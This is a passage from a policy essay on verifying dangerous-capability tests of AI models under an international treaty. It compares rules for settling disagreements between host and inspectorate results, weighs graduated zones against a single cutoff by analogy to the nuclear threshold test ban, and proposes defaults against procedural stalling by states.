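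States can make a two-zone gap more informative by using a longer test or by giving both parties the same tasks. With 400 tasks and a zone from 227 to 249, honest testers would be two zones apart at most about 3% of the time. If only a quarter of the variance in a score comes from the model's answers, as in the programming tests by Zhou and colleagues, two honest parties who give a borderline model the same 100 tasks will be two zones apart only about 1% of the time. A gap that large would then point strongly to a difference in method or to bad faith. Sharing tasks lets the host see them, so the inspectorate should reveal them only when both tests begin and retire them afterwards.

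### Whose result should count?

A treaty could apply the stricter result. It could also pool both sets of tasks and impose full duties at 117 or more successes out of 200, or send every disagreement to a third laboratory and use the middle of the three results. All three rules work fairly well when the testers are honest and use separate tasks, but they show weaknesses when one side invents its result.

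| Rule | Dangerous models with full duties, honest testers | The same, if the host always reports 50 | Acceptable models with full duties, honest testers | The same, if the inspectorate always reports 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter result governs | 91% | 70% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Pooled results | 98% | 38% | 1.0% | 38% |
| Middle of three results | 79% | 49% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

Pooling the results is the most accurate rule when both laboratories are honest, for the same reason it works for retests. It is a bad rule for rival states, because the host could cancel much of what an honest inspectorate finds by inventing a score. The score wouldn't need to be very low, since 50, the average for an acceptable model, would be enough.

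Using the stricter result protects best against a dishonest host, because a false green from the host does not change the inspectorate's own finding. But it also lets the inspectorate, or a rival state that controls it, impose full duties on any model. States with leading AI companies would probably refuse this rule unless they trusted the inspectorate completely.

Using a third laboratory protects best against false accusations. With honest testers, this rule leaves about 21% of dangerous models in the intermediate zone, so it depends heavily on the requirements that apply there. It also requires a third test for 64% of models with a true rate of 60%. The parties have to find a laboratory they both trust, and they should choose it before a dispute arises.

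States could workably let the stricter result decide the interim duties and the third laboratory decide the final ones. A dishonest inspectorate could then burden an acceptable model for a few weeks but not permanently, and a dishonest host could not use a false green result to avoid limited duties during the third test. If the inspectorate and the third laboratory used the same faulty method, the host would need a right to demand calibration on a reference model.

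Many states could not run such a test themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and foreign experts, assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively weak in technical evaluation and verification. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and coordinating evaluations so that results are comparable. The report does not represent any government's position, and it excludes military uses, where states would have the most to hide. Still, its findings suggest that the second and third laboratories would have to be shared institutions, at least at first.

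### Zones or a bright line between states?

Graduated zones reduce false accusations. If an inspectorate tests 20 acceptable models a year, a single cutoff at 60 gives a 44% chance of at least one false accusation. If the red zone begins at 63, the chance is 11%. A single cutoff at 63 would reduce false accusations equally well but would clear about 30% of dangerous models. With zones, about two of the 20 acceptable models would lead to a consultation each year, which is a small burden if consultations are routine.

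The zone also gives governments an option between silence and a public accusation. A government that has accused another of cheating can't easily withdraw the claim when better data arrive, and the accused government has to respond to protect its reputation. An "intermediate" result lets both send technicians to compare test settings without admitting anything.

But a consultation clause helps only if the participants have useful data to exchange, as the nuclear case shows. The understanding provided for consultation, and the United States raised its concerns privately. It still made public accusations later, partly because the two sides lacked calibration data that could have settled the matter.

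Defenders of a single cutoff can point to the same treaty. Its 150-kiloton limit was simple enough for leaders to agree on at a summit, and the available evidence is consistent with both countries having observed it for more than a decade before ratification. A graded schedule would have needed more negotiation and more intrusive monitoring. States would also find it harder to agree on two zone edges for AI than on one, especially since the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues did not reach a consensus on how to justify a particular threshold.

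A bright line is also harder to erode than a zone. Negotiators can widen a politically set tolerance, as they did with the conformity factor for cars, and a state could come to treat the top of the zone as the real limit. The nuclear understanding guarded against this by excusing only one or two breaches a year.

An AI treaty should not give developers an allowance of that kind for models confirmed to be dangerous, though it should excuse doubtful readings. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned that a single undetected test above the limit would give a country little military advantage, because the country would need a sustained programme to benefit. But one dangerous model can be enough to give its owner an advantage, because the owner can copy it and keep using it.

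States could combine the two approaches. They could draw a bright line around an act that is easy to observe and impossible to reverse, such as publishing the weights of any model that has not been cleared, and use zones to judge whether a model is dangerous, since those test results are noisy. The 1990 protocol has a similar structure, with a fixed limit of 150 kilotons and graduated scrutiny of tests below it.

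### Stalling in the middle

The most serious objection to zones is that a state could keep a model in the intermediate zone for as long as it is useful. The state couldn't rely on chance to do this, because even a model whose true rate is in the middle of the zone would test there only about 46% of the time, and in four independent tests in a row only about 4% of the time. It would have to stall through procedure, by disputing the software, refusing a laboratory or replacing the model with a slightly different version whenever a result was due.

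If a model is useful for six months and each round of consultation takes three, two rounds take up all of that time. A regulator can impose a default on a company when a deadline passes, but no authority can do that to a state, so the default has to take effect without the host state's consent. For example, the treaty could classify the model as red after 30 working days and allow the other parties to suspend specified benefits, such as chip exports or access to shared research, until a third test clears it.

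The treaty could also limit how many models a state may have in the zone at once. With a limit of two, a third doubtful model would count as red until one of the others was resolved. This would adapt the nuclear cap on breaches to discourage stalling, because an unresolved model would take up a place that the next one might need. Time already spent on a model should carry over to its successor, so that a state cannot restart the count by changing the version number.

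An honest state would sometimes face penalties under these rules because of a slow laboratory or a run of bad luck. A short extension would help with a slow laboratory, as it would for a company. The extension would need a fixed limit, because the other states could not tell an honest dispute about methods from deliberate stalling until the model had already served its purpose.
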